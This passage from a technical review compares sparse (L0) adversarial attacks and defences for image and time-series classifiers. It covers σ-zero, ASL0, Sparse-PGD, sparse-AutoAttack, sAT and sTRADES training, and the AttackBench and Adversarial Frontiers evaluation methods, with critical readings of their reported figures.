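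The paper reports that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations. It lost on C4, where one version of Sparse-PGD succeeded on 55.9% of images with 24 features allowed, compared with 55.7% for σ-zero. With 50 features, the rates were 84.6% and 82.7%.

The count of 17 slightly overstates σ-zero's advantage. With 24 features allowed, another attack also beat σ-zero on one MNIST network and three more CIFAR-10 networks. Each gap was under one percentage point, and σ-zero generally tied or led at larger budgets. On the other seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero led at 24 features, by up to 10.8 points.

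Its lead was clearer on ImageNet. On I4, with 100 features allowed, it succeeded on 78.8% of images, compared with 66.3% for the better version of Sparse-PGD and 45.9% for Sparse-RS. It took 0.7 seconds per image, while the others took at least 1 second.

The limit of 2,000 forward passes is low for Sparse-RS, which Croce and colleagues usually ran for 10,000. When Cinà and colleagues allowed it 10,000 passes and the gradient attacks 5,000 steps, Sparse-RS's success rate on C1 with 24 features allowed rose from 72.5% to 82.9%, overtaking σ-zero's, which rose from 77.1% to 80.9%. On C2, which is trained against L2 changes, σ-zero's lead over Sparse-RS shrank from 16 points to 7. The longer runs helped Sparse-RS much less on I4, where σ-zero still led by more than 28 points.

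All of these results count changed features. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* allowed changes to 20 pixels instead, the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks still classified between 19% and 37% of images correctly under σ-zero, several times as many as under the best attacks.

### Where the default settings fail

Cinà and colleagues say one advantage of σ-zero is that it needs no time-consuming tuning. This holds for the 18 networks in their main comparison, none of which had been trained specifically against L0 changes. For the version published at ICLR 2025, they added two CIFAR-10 networks that had been trained against such changes.

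On the first of these, when the attacks could change up to 24 features, σ-zero succeeded on 12.4% of images with its default settings, while FMN succeeded on 39.6%. Changing σ to 1 and the starting threshold to 0.1 raised σ-zero's rate to 44.8%. On the second network, σ-zero's rate likewise rose from 18.5% to 54.6%, while FMN reached 48.3%.

An evaluator using the default settings would have reported a robust accuracy of 87.6% for the first network, but changing two settings lowers it to 55.2%. With a σ of 1, the surrogate also approximates a count poorly, because a complete change from 0 to 1 adds only one half and small changes add roughly their squares, as they do in a squared L2 length. The choice of σ mattered little on the earlier networks, but it therefore does matter on networks trained against sparse changes, which are the ones an L0 evaluation most needs to measure accurately.

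### ASL0: a similar surrogate for time series

In August 2024, Liu, Li and Chen proposed a method called ASL0 in *Evaluating Model Robustness Using Adaptive Sparse L0 Regularization*. They say it balances precision and speed better than existing L0 attacks. They tested it on networks that classify time series (sequences of measurements, such as heart signals), using a public archive of 128 datasets.

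ASL0's surrogate is nearly the same as σ-zero's:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ²).

Squaring σ only changes the scale, so σ-zero's setting of 0.001 corresponds to about 0.03 in ASL0. The main difference is that ASL0 adjusts σ during the run. It reduces σ when a perturbation does better than before, which makes the surrogate more like a count, and increases σ otherwise. ASL0 adds the surrogate to a misclassification loss with a fixed weight, 0.00001 in the experiments. It has no step that sets small changes to exactly zero.

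Liu and colleagues used the same gradient attack to compare ASL0 with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty and no penalty. The table gives their results for ASL0, L1 and no penalty on four networks. "Distance" is the average L2 length of the successful perturbations, and "near zero" is the reported number of entries smaller than 0.000001. The paper doesn't give a unit for time.

| Network | Penalty | Success rate | Distance | Near zero | Time |
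|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | ASL0 | 59% | 0.57 | 14.5 | 129 |
| | L1 | 60% | 0.65 | 10.6 | 136 |
| | None | 60% | 0.67 | 0.2 | 102 |
| ResNet18 | ASL0 | 90% | 0.22 | 27.2 | 124 |
| | L1 | 90% | 0.25 | 37.2 | 137 |
| | None | 91% | 0.27 | 0.5 | 32 |
| MACNN | ASL0 | 40% | 0.16 | 220.7 | 68 |
| | L1 | 38% | 0.16 | 241.6 | 77 |
| | None | 58% | 0.45 | 1.3 | 66 |
| LSTMFCN | ASL0 | 68% | 0.44 | 32.5 | 40 |
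| | L1 | 73% | 0.56 | 45.7 | 42 |
| | None | 73% | 0.62 | 0.8 | 30 |

On Inception and ResNet18, ASL0 reduced the average L2 size of successful perturbations with almost no drop in success rate. On MACNN, the average size fell by much more, but the success rate dropped from 58% to 40%. Since the average covers only successful attacks, part of the reduction in size may come from excluding series that were harder to attack.

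None of these figures is an L0 count. L2 length is a poor guide to the L0 count, because hundreds of tiny changes can have a shorter L2 length than a single large change. The near-zero figures are closer to an L0 count, but they are hard to interpret without the lengths of the series. If a series has 500 entries and 27 of the changes are near zero, the attack has still changed the other 473. Judged by the near-zero figures, the plain L1 penalty also produces sparser changes than ASL0 on three of the four networks.

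The running times don't support the claim of efficiency either. ASL0 was 5% to 12% faster than the L1 penalty, but on every network it was slower than the attack with no penalty, and on ResNet18 it took almost four times as long. Computing any of these penalties takes little work compared with a pass through a network, so the large gap on ResNet18 may come from longer runs or different conditions rather than from the penalties themselves.

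Liu and colleagues did not compare ASL0 with σ-zero or any other L0 attack. Their results are evidence that a smooth count can reduce the L2 norm of time-series perturbations, but they don't show how many entries ASL0 changes or whether it is faster or more precise than existing L0 attacks. In σ-zero's own tests, the attack changed nearly every feature when run without deletion, which is a reason to doubt that ASL0 changes only a few entries.

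## 2024 and 2025: fixed pixel budgets, and defences trained against sparse attacks

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack, whereas Sparse-PGD works with a fixed budget of pixels. *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (2024) introduced Sparse-PGD, the ensemble sparse-AutoAttack and two defences trained against Sparse-PGD. Zhong and Liu later published an extended version of the work with many more tests.

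### Separating where from how much

Sparse-PGD splits the perturbation δ into two parts, so that for each pixel

δ = m · p.

The mask m is 1 for the pixels that change and 0 for the others, and has at most k ones. The values p hold a proposed colour change for every pixel, including those outside the mask. An earlier attack, SAIF, also separated the mask from the values, but Zhong and Liu found that it tends to get stuck.

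A mask of zeros and ones can't change gradually, so Sparse-PGD gives each pixel a continuous score s and derives the mask from the scores. It starts with random scores and values, then repeats these steps:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass on the altered image. This gives the gradient G of the loss, which rises as the network becomes less confident in the true class.
2. Multiply G by p for each pixel and add up the colour channels. This estimates how much the pixel's proposed change would raise the loss. Multiply the result by the slope of the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1.
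3. Move the scores in the direction of these estimates. On CIFAR-10 the whole step has an L2 length of 8, which is about 0.25 per pixel.
4. Move the proposed colour changes by 0.25 up or down, depending on the sign of the gradient, and clip them so that the colours stay valid.
5. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores.

Step 5 has no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually does not change the mask. The attack therefore computes the estimates in step 2 as if the values were multiplied directly by the sigmoid of the scores.

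The split avoids a problem with PGD₀, which tends to discard the change to a new pixel while that change is still small. With the split, a pixel's place in the mask depends on its score rather than on how far it has already moved. Suppose k = 1, pixel A has a score of 1.0, and pixel B has a score of 0.9 and a proposed change of 0.8. If the next step raises B's score to 1.1 and leaves A's alone, B replaces A immediately with a change of about 0.8.

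### Two gradients and a redrawn mask

Sparse-PGD has two versions, which differ in step 4. The projected version multiplies the gradient by the mask, so it updates the colours of only the k pixels that currently change. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid of the scores instead. The sigmoid is always positive and the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so this version in effect updates every colour value in the image.

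The projected version refines the perturbation that the network receives, while the unprojected version also adjusts the values of pixels that might enter the mask later. Zhong and Liu describe this as a trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

Both versions can get stuck on one mask, because the scores may shift for many steps without changing which k pixels rank highest. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row and the network still classifies the image correctly, the attack draws new random scores but keeps the proposed colour changes.

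Zhong and Liu added the parts of the projected version one at a time, starting from PGD₀ without restarts. They used a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 changes and allowed 20 pixels to change. PGD₀ left robust accuracy at 49.4%. Splitting the perturbation into a mask and values weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and redrawing stalled masks lowered it further to 18.1%. The exact waiting time hardly mattered, since redrawing a mask after it had stayed unchanged for anywhere from one to ten steps gave between 18.1% and 18.5%.

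### Three attacks in sequence

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then the random search Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Zhong and Liu modelled this sequence on AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for L∞ and L2 changes. They left out AutoAttack's adaptive step sizes, momentum and special loss function because none of them improved the L0 attacks.

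An image that survives the whole cascade requires 30,000 forward passes and 20,000 backward passes. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the first attack breaks every image when allowed to change 20 pixels, so the other two never run. On one of the defended networks, the cascade saved no time: it took 148 minutes for 1,000 images, while the three attacks run separately took 45, 42 and 59 minutes, or 146 in total.

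The table shows the robust accuracy of four defended CIFAR-10 networks when an attack may change up to 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu tuned Sparse-RS, which made it stronger than it was with its original settings.

| Network | Unprojected | Projected | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-trained | 14.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| L2-trained, A | 5.8% | 6.3% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| L2-trained, B | 19.2% | 15.8% | 18.8% | 14.1% |
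| L1-trained | 18.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |

Each attack is the strongest on at least one network. The ensemble also beats its best member on every network, so the attacks must fail on different images. On the L∞-trained network, for example, the two Sparse-PGD runs broke an additional 1.8% of the test set that Sparse-RS had failed to break.

How much the random search, Sparse-RS, adds depends on the network. In tests reported in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the two Sparse-PGD runs together reduced an L∞-trained network's robust accuracy to 9.7%, and adding Sparse-RS lowered it to 7.6%. On an L2-trained network, adding Sparse-RS lowered robust accuracy only from 4.9% to 4.7%.

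### Why training needs a cheap attack

Adversarial training is the most common way to make a network more robust. For every batch of training images, it runs an attack on the current network and then adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly. The network changes after each batch, so the attack has to start again each time training returns to an image.

Zhong and Liu made 100 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, attacking each image once per pass, for a total of five million attacks. At the speed they measured on their defended network, running the projected attack with 10,000 steps each time would take about 146 days on one graphics card. They therefore used 20 steps, which would take about seven hours.

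An attack used for training must do well in its first few iterations, and Sparse-RS does not. It was competitive with Sparse-PGD after 10,000 iterations but much weaker with fewer than 100. In 20 iterations, it can test only about 20 random candidates. Training with 20-iteration Sparse-RS gave such poor results that Zhong and Liu left those results out of their comparison.

Sparse-PGD was used to train two kinds of defended network, sAT and sTRADES. sAT learns only from altered images. sTRADES learns from the original images, with an added penalty if the network's prediction changes when the image is altered. It is named after TRADES, an established training method that balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness.

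Training both networks required changes to the attack. During training, Sparse-PGD may alter 120 pixels, six times the budget of 20 used for testing. When Zhong and Liu trained sTRADES with 20 pixels, its robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack was 34.0%, compared with 61.7% for 120 pixels and 55.5% for 200. The larger budget probably compensates for the short run, since a short search with 120 pixels can do as much damage as a longer one with 20.

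The training attack also redraws the mask after ten steps without a change, rather than the usual three. It runs for only 20 steps, so frequent redrawing leaves little time to improve any one mask. Training with a three-step wait lowered sTRADES's robust accuracy to 51.7%.

### Robust against which attack?

The table gives the robust accuracy that Zhong and Liu reported for sAT and sTRADES with 20 pixels allowed. It also includes a network trained against PGD₀.

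| Attack | PGD₀-trained | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 84.5% | 89.8% |
| SparseFool | 62.8% | 81.2% | 88.3% |
| PGD₀ | 56.0% | 78.0% | 86.1% |
| SAIF | 47.9% | 76.6% | 84.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 9.9% | 75.9% | 84.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 21.6% | 75.3% | 81.7% |
| CornerSearch | 16.5% | 52.1% | 69.9% |
| Sparse-RS | 2.9% | 36.2% | 61.8% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 2.4% | 36.2% | 61.7% |

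An ensemble of other attacks breaks nearly every image on the PGD₀-trained network with 20 pixels, though PGD₀ itself fails on most of them. Sparse-PGD reveals most of that weakness, but it similarly overestimates the robustness of networks trained against it. On sAT, both versions of Sparse-PGD leave about 75% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS leaves 36.2%.

Running a gradient attack for longer doesn't remove the blind spot. The Sparse-PGD runs in the table used 10,000 steps, 500 times as many as the training attack, but CornerSearch, a gradient-free attack from 2019, still did better on sAT by 23 percentage points.

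sAT and sTRADES are nevertheless much more robust than the other networks in this test. Under sparse-AutoAttack, the best network not trained against L0 changes was the L1-trained one, with 16.9%.

### How a network overfits to its training attack

In adversarial training, the loss falls when the network classifies the attack's images correctly, whatever the reason. The network can become less sensitive to changes in a few pixels, as intended, or it can learn to mask its gradients so that the attack picks harmless pixels. If it masks its gradients, the perturbations that fool it still exist.

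Measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* suggest that this happened in sAT and sTRADES. The paper compares the gradient's ranking of the unchanged pixels, partway through a search, with the true effect of changing each one. The rank correlation was between 0.11 and 0.28 on nine networks trained against L∞ or L2 changes, but −0.24 on sAT and −0.17 on sTRADES. On those two networks, the pixels the gradient ranked highest therefore tended to be worse choices than average.

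Unlike Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD moves to each new mask without checking whether the loss has improved, so it has no protection against misleading gradients.

Zhong and Liu instead attribute the failure of gradient attacks to the non-convex set of allowed perturbations, because cutting the perturbation back to k pixels after each step can take an attack far from the direction of the gradient. This may contribute, but it can't explain why the ranking is reversed on these two networks and not on the other nine.

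Varying the training attack makes overfitting harder. For each batch, Zhong and Liu choose at random between the projected and unprojected versions of Sparse-PGD. Under sparse-AutoAttack, sTRADES had a robust accuracy of 41.5% when trained with only the projected version and 39.4% with only the unprojected version. Switching every five passes through the training set gave 51.5%, and choosing at random for each batch gave 61.7%. The random choice adds no computation. However, both versions rely on the gradient, which may be why the mixture still leaves a large gap between Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS.

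### The collapse of single-step training

Training with twenty attack steps per image still takes about ten times as much computation as training with one. Training against L∞ changes can work with one-step attacks, but it sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack and loses its robustness to stronger ones.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l₀ Bounded Perturbations*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that cutting the training attack from 20 steps to one lowered robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. Methods that prevent this collapse for other norms did not solve the problem for L0.

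Zhong and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor choices of pixels. A one-step L∞ attack changes every pixel, so the only choice is whether to raise or lower each value. A one-step L0 attack also requires choosing which pixels to change, with no later steps to correct a bad choice. The network then trains on perturbations that do little harm and never on the damaging ones.

Allowing more pixels during training helps somewhat, because a larger set is more likely to include damaging pixels, but it also makes training unstable. Zhong and colleagues found that the loss changes more abruptly with the network's parameters than it does in training for other norms, which makes the collapse worse.

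To prevent the collapse, Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. Soft labels train the network to have high confidence in the true class instead of complete certainty. A trade-off loss, like the one in sTRADES, combines the loss on original images with a term for altered ones. The one-step results fit this explanation, since sTRADES kept half of its robustness while sAT lost all of it. They report that the combined method prevents the collapse and narrows the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

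### Attacks of a different kind

An evaluation that used only Sparse-RS would also miss some weaknesses. Zhong and Liu trained a traffic-sign classifier against PGD₀ on images of 224 by 224 pixels. With 600 pixels allowed, its robust accuracy was 37.6% under Sparse-RS and 0% under both versions of Sparse-PGD. A random search has far more pixels to choose from at this size, so a gradient that points the right way helps more.

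Some recent evaluations still use only one kind of attack. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical test that detects adversarial examples in a batch of inputs. Their L0 experiment uses only Sparse-PGD, with 10 to 100 pixels changed, and the test detects the altered batches every time. They didn't train the test against Sparse-PGD, so it can't have overfitted as sAT did, but the result doesn't show whether it would detect perturbations that a random search finds.

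Even sparse-AutoAttack can badly overstate robustness. Zhong and Liu also built versions of its attacks that change square patches instead of scattered pixels. In the patch version of Sparse-PGD, each score belongs to a possible patch position, and the mask covers every pixel in the chosen patches. The table compares the scattered-pixel and patch versions of sparse-AutoAttack on sTRADES for CIFAR-10 and on an sAT network for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

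| Network | Allowed change | Pixels changed, at most | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | Any 20 pixels | 20 | 61.7% |
| | Two 3 × 3 patches | 18 | 46.7% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | Any 200 pixels | 200 | 61.2% |
| | One 14 × 14 patch | 196 | 14.6% |
| | Two 10 × 10 patches | 200 | 10.0% |

Zhong and Liu take the low patch figures as evidence that adversarial training gives limited protection against unfamiliar types of perturbation. Networks trained against the same patches did better, reaching 72.3% for two 3 × 3 patches and 35.8% for two 10 × 10 patches.

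But these patches are also within the pixel budgets. An attacker who can change any 200 pixels can choose two 10 × 10 squares, so the robust accuracy of the ImageNet-100 network at 200 pixels can't be higher than 10.0%. The ordinary version of sparse-AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by at least 51 percentage points in this case, and by at least 15 points for sTRADES at 20 pixels. These figures assume that the patch tests used the same trained networks, which is likely because their accuracy without an attack is identical.

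The patch attacks probably do better because they have far fewer sets of pixels to search. A 3 × 3 patch can go in 900 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, which gives about 400,000 pairs of patches, compared with 5.5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels.

The step length may matter as well. For patches, Zhong and Liu changed the colours in steps of 0.0125, instead of the 0.25 they used for scattered pixels. When they attacked sTRADES with one 5 × 5 patch, the projected version of Sparse-PGD left 58.1% of images correctly classified with the longer steps and 26.7% with the shorter ones. They had chosen the longer steps by testing an L1-trained network, on which step length made little difference. Shorter steps might make the ordinary version of Sparse-PGD stronger on sTRADES too.

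## How the strength of attacks is compared

A new attack usually beats its predecessors in the paper that introduces it. Cinà and colleagues created the benchmark AttackBench because such papers choose different networks, measures and limits on computation, which makes it hard to combine their results into one ranking. How attacks are compared also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk AI systems. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that a guarantee of robustness may be invalid if it relies on a flawed test.

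### From one number to a curve

Suppose two attacks run on the same five images, all of which the network classifies correctly. Attack A finds perturbations of 3, 5 and 9 features and fails on the other two images. Attack B finds perturbations of 4, 8, 9, 40 and 60 features. Whether A or B looks stronger depends on the measure.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, 5 features | 40% | 20% |
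| Success rate, 10 features | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate, 60 features | 60% | 100% |
| Median, with failures counted as infinite | 9 | 9 |
| Mean of the successes | 5.7 | 24.2 |

The mean of the successes is the most misleading figure, because A's failures on the two hardest images lower its average. In the σ-zero paper, Cinà and colleagues avoid this by treating a failure as an infinitely large perturbation and reporting the median. The median is the budget at which the attack fools the network on half of the images, and Mura and colleagues prefer it because outliers affect it less than they affect the mean. Here the median is 9 for both attacks, so it doesn't show that A fails on 40% of the images.

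The robustness curve shows an attack's success rate at every budget. A's curve levels off at 40% robust accuracy, however large the budget gets. This suggests that the attack is not working properly, because an L0 attack with an unlimited budget can replace the whole image and should always succeed. Cinà and colleagues therefore also report each attack's success rate with no limit on the perturbation, to check for this problem.

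The area under the curve summarizes the curve in one number. Each image stays correctly classified until the budget reaches the size of its perturbation, so the area up to some maximum budget is the average perturbation size, with failures and larger perturbations counted as the maximum. The choice of maximum can change which attack ranks as stronger. With a maximum of 60 features, the areas are 27.4 for A and 24.2 for B, so B is stronger, but with a maximum of 10 features, they are 7.4 and 8.2, so A is stronger. Areas on different networks aren't directly comparable, because a network that misclassifies many unaltered images starts with a lower curve.

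### What the cost figures count

Which of two attacks is stronger can also depend on the amount of computation. *RLGPA* (2026) introduces a black-box attack that sees only the network's predicted label. In one test, the older attack SparseEvo was ahead after half of the allowed queries, but the new attack was clearly ahead at the end. The paper plots success against perturbation size and perturbation size against queries. It uses the gradient-based attacks σ-zero and PGD₀ only as references for perturbation size and leaves them out of its claims about query efficiency.

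For gradient attacks, researchers disagree about how to count a backward pass. AttackBench counts it as one query, the same as a forward pass, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts it as two units.

| Run | Backward pass counts once | Backward pass counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gradient steps | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 steps of random search | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack on an image that survives | 50,000 | 70,000 |

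The choice of convention affects what counts as a fair comparison. Cinà and colleagues gave Sparse-RS 2,000 forward passes to match 1,000 steps of σ-zero. Under the other convention, Sparse-RS would have received 3,000.

Neither count predicts running time well. Sparse-RS uses a third as many units per step as the attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, but its official code took 277 to 423 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the other attack took 138 to 166. In one of the AttackBench tests, PGD₀ took almost twice as long as σ-zero despite making slightly fewer passes.

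A pass count can also omit work that an attack does in batches. The published figures for the Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA) apparently omitted such work. AttackBench's counter recorded an average of 388 forward passes and 18 backward passes for VFGA on CIFAR-10. That is 21 or 22 forward passes per backward pass, about what the attack's 20 candidates per step require.

VFGA also stops at its first success, so the number of queries it uses depends on how easily the network is fooled. It averaged 142 queries per image on one CIFAR-10 network and 804 on another, while σ-zero used the maximum number allowed on both because it kept searching for smaller perturbations. AutoAttack's query count varies even more. When Scionis and colleagues ran it with an L∞ limit, it averaged 192 queries per image on a network that it broke completely and 6,691 on one of the most robust. The average number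 of queries an attack uses on weak networks therefore doesn't reliably predict how many it will use on a strong one.

### Restarts, units and chance

Comparing one attack's best result over several runs with a single run of another is also unfair. If a single run has a 30% chance of breaking an image, five independent runs have an 83% chance. Someone who compares those five runs with one run of a slightly better attack would wrongly conclude that the weaker attack is stronger. Giving both attacks the same total number of passes, including those used for restarts, solves this.

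Counting perturbation size in pixels or in features (the individual colour values of a pixel) can also change which attack is better. Suppose one attack changes all three colour values in each of eight pixels, and another changes one colour value in each of 20 pixels. The first attack changes fewer pixels (8 against 20) but more features (24 against 20). A benchmark that counts features therefore puts attacks designed to change whole pixels at a disadvantage, and a benchmark that counts pixels does the same to attacks designed to change single features.

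Small differences between attacks may be due to chance. On 1,000 images, a difference of 0.4 percentage points is only four images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses McNemar's test, which counts only the images that one attack breaks and the other doesn't. If the attacks are equally strong, these images should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would still happen by chance about a third of the time, so it is weak evidence that one attack is stronger. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would happen only about 3% of the time.

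### Equal limits in AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, drawn from six software libraries and the original researchers' code. They tested the attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps, and almost always ran with its default settings.

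A program wrapped around each network enforces the limit without changing the attack's code. It counts the passes for each image, and once an attack has used its 2,000 queries, it returns a correct classification and a gradient of zero. The attack can then finish without crashing, but it makes no further progress. The program also saves the smallest successful perturbation, because some implementations return the last one even if an earlier one was better.

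AttackBench runs fixed-budget attacks such as PGD₀ repeatedly with different budgets. For L0, the search starts at 100, then halves the budget if the attack succeeds and doubles it if the attack fails. Once the attack has succeeded at one budget and failed at another, the search keeps trying the midpoint between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each run gets only about 100 gradient steps.

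### The attack frontier and the optimality index

The true minimum for each image is unknown, so Cinà and colleagues use the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found. Plotting robust accuracy with these perturbations gives the attack frontier. They then score each attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

index = (aE − area under the attack's curve) / (aE − area under the frontier).

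Here a is the network's ordinary accuracy and E is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. An attack that never succeeds has area aE, so it scores 0, and an attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1.

Suppose the network classifies three images correctly, so a = 1. The smallest perturbations found by any attack change 4, 10 and 16 features, while those found by the attack being scored change 6, 15 and 20. The frontier reaches zero at 16 features, so E = 16.

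- The area under the frontier is (4 + 10 + 16) / 3 = 10.
- The area under the attack's curve is (6 + 15 + 16) / 3 = 12.33. The 20 counts as 16 because the area stops there.
- The index is (16 − 12.33) / (16 − 10) = 0.61.

At a budget of 5 features, the attack fools the network on no image, so the robust accuracy it gives is 100%. The frontier gives 67%, because another attack fools the network on the first image with 4 features.

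An index close to 1 doesn't rule out such errors. Adding a fourth image on which both the attack and the frontier need 100 features raises E to 100, changes the two areas to 35.25 and 32.5, and raises the index to 0.96. The attack is as weak as before on the first three images, and at a budget of 5 it still gives 100% where the frontier gives 75%. A few very robust images can therefore push the index of every attack towards 1, so a difference of a few points may matter a lot at small budgets.

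### The L0 ranking

The table gives the averages for the L0 attacks on the five CIFAR-10 networks, with the index as a percentage. The success rate counts successful attacks with perturbations of any size.

| Attack | Index | Success rate | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 98.4 | 100% | 999 | 999 |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | 85.3 | 98.7% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| VFGA | 80.2 | 94.4% | 388 | 18 |
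| PGD₀ | 66.7 | 100% | 919 | 901 |
| Primal-dual | 39.3 | 99.5% | 913 | 913 |

On ImageNet, σ-zero scored 99.8 and Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) again came second. VFGA scored 71.2, but it fooled the networks on only 63.6% of images within the query limit. The primal-dual attack scored 53.6, overtaking PGD₀, which scored 39.2.

σ-zero leads by a large margin, but the order of the other attacks varies from network to network. On a network with a certified defence, VFGA scored 94.3 and FMN 84.5. On a network designed to obscure its gradients, PGD₀ scored 91.0, ahead of VFGA at 87.5. PGD₀'s average of 66.7 may also be partly due to the budget search, which leaves each run only about half as many steps as Croce and Hein used.

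AttackBench's conditions suited σ-zero in some ways. The query limit matches σ-zero's usual run of 1,000 steps, and the benchmark included no networks trained against L0 changes, which are the main ones on which σ-zero's default settings work badly. Some researchers helped create both σ-zero and AttackBench. How the scores are calculated leaves little room for bias, but the choice of attacks matters more. The L0 ranking covers only five attacks. It omits Brendel and Bethge's attack, the closest rival to σ-zero in several earlier tests, and Sparse-RS, because the benchmark covers only attacks that use gradients.

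### When the code is at fault

Two implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. The L1 version of APGD scored 90.9 on CIFAR-10 with its original code and about 26 with the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starts, which was one in the original and five in the library. Extra starts usually make an attack stronger, but here they used up the queries at the first few budgets, so the attack ended before it could try smaller budgets.

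On ImageNet, the original code for APGD was weaker than the version in the AdvLib library. The original scored 36.2 for L2 changes and 39.1 for L∞ changes, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9 and 97.0. The two versions use different loss functions by default. An evaluator who reports only that a network "survived APGD" therefore leaves out which version and loss function were used, and these could change the result completely.

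Some programs fail outright. The L0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library crashed while cutting the perturbation back to its budget. The original code for Brendel and Bethge's attack crashed if even one image in a batch had no misclassified starting point. In the L1 tests, Foolbox's version of the same attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on only 5% of images. It averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it probably used up its queries searching for a starting point.

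Cinà and colleagues advise evaluators to check an implementation carefully before relying on it. Even a simple check can reveal a problem. If an L0 attack fails on some images with no limit on its budget, something is wrong, and evaluators can see this without comparing it with another attack.

### Spending a limited number of queries

No attack in AttackBench scored 100 on average, so each one missed smaller perturbations that another attack found. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image should therefore give a more accurate curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al., July 2026) works out how to divide a limited number of queries among the attacks.

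The L0 pool contains σ-zero, the primal-dual attack and FMN. Each attack is run once normally, five times from random starting points, and once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes, with that class as the target. A targeted run still counts as a success if the network predicts any wrong class. With up to 1,000 queries per run, the 45 runs together use up to 45,000 queries per image.

Scionis and colleagues ran the whole pool on 17 networks and recorded the size of the best perturbation after every 10 queries. From these records, they could calculate how any division of the queries would have performed without running the attacks again. Their algorithm starts with no queries assigned and works as follows:

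1. Consider each run, and each larger number of queries it could receive, from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100.
2. Calculate how much the change would raise the optimality index, averaged over the 17 networks, and divide this by the number of extra queries.
3. Make the change with the highest gain per query. Repeat until the queries run out or no change helps.

Suppose 100 more queries for σ-zero would raise the index by 0.1 points, while 200 queries for FMN would raise it by 0.3. The gains per 100 queries are 0.1 and 0.15, so the algorithm chooses FMN.

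A greedy choice works better for choosing runs than for choosing pixels. Two features can be useless separately and decisive together, as u and v were in the earlier example, but the combined gain of two runs is never larger than the sum of their separate gains, because only the smaller of their perturbations counts for each image. The algorithm's rules restrict the greedy choice slightly, since the algorithm can use a random restart only if the same attack's ordinary run already has some queries.

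The table gives the resulting L0 ensembles for totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

| Runs | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero, ordinary | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| σ-zero, restarts | 2,400 | 3,400 | 4,400 |
| σ-zero, aimed at a class | 0 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Primal-dual, ordinary | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Primal-dual, restarts | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Primal-dual, aimed at a class | 0 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
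| FMN, ordinary | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| FMN, restarts | 0 | 0 | 100 |

σ-zero gets most of the queries, but its share falls from 80% to 71% as the total rises. The primal-dual attack, last in the CIFAR-10 ranking, gets far more queries than FMN, which came second. This can happen because an attack is given queries for doing well on the images where the others do badly, whatever its average strength. The primal-dual attack may also be stronger here than in AttackBench, because Scionis and colleagues replaced its L0 count with the relaxed norm for p = 2/3 to get sparser perturbations.

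They then tested the ensembles on 13 networks that had not been used to choose them. With 12,000 queries, the L0 index was between 98.1 and 99.8 on each network. The ensembles thus nearly match the full pool with about a quarter of its queries. The 12,000 queries don't include those used to build the ensembles, which required running the full pool on the 17 training networks.

An evaluator can also start with 4,000 queries and continue the same runs later, because each larger ensemble contains the smaller one. The measured curve cannot rise as the number of queries increases.

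### Ranking the defences

Public rankings of robust networks usually compare them at one budget, but robustness curves can cross. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 of the networks moved by at least five places. They therefore propose an index for defences that covers the whole curve.

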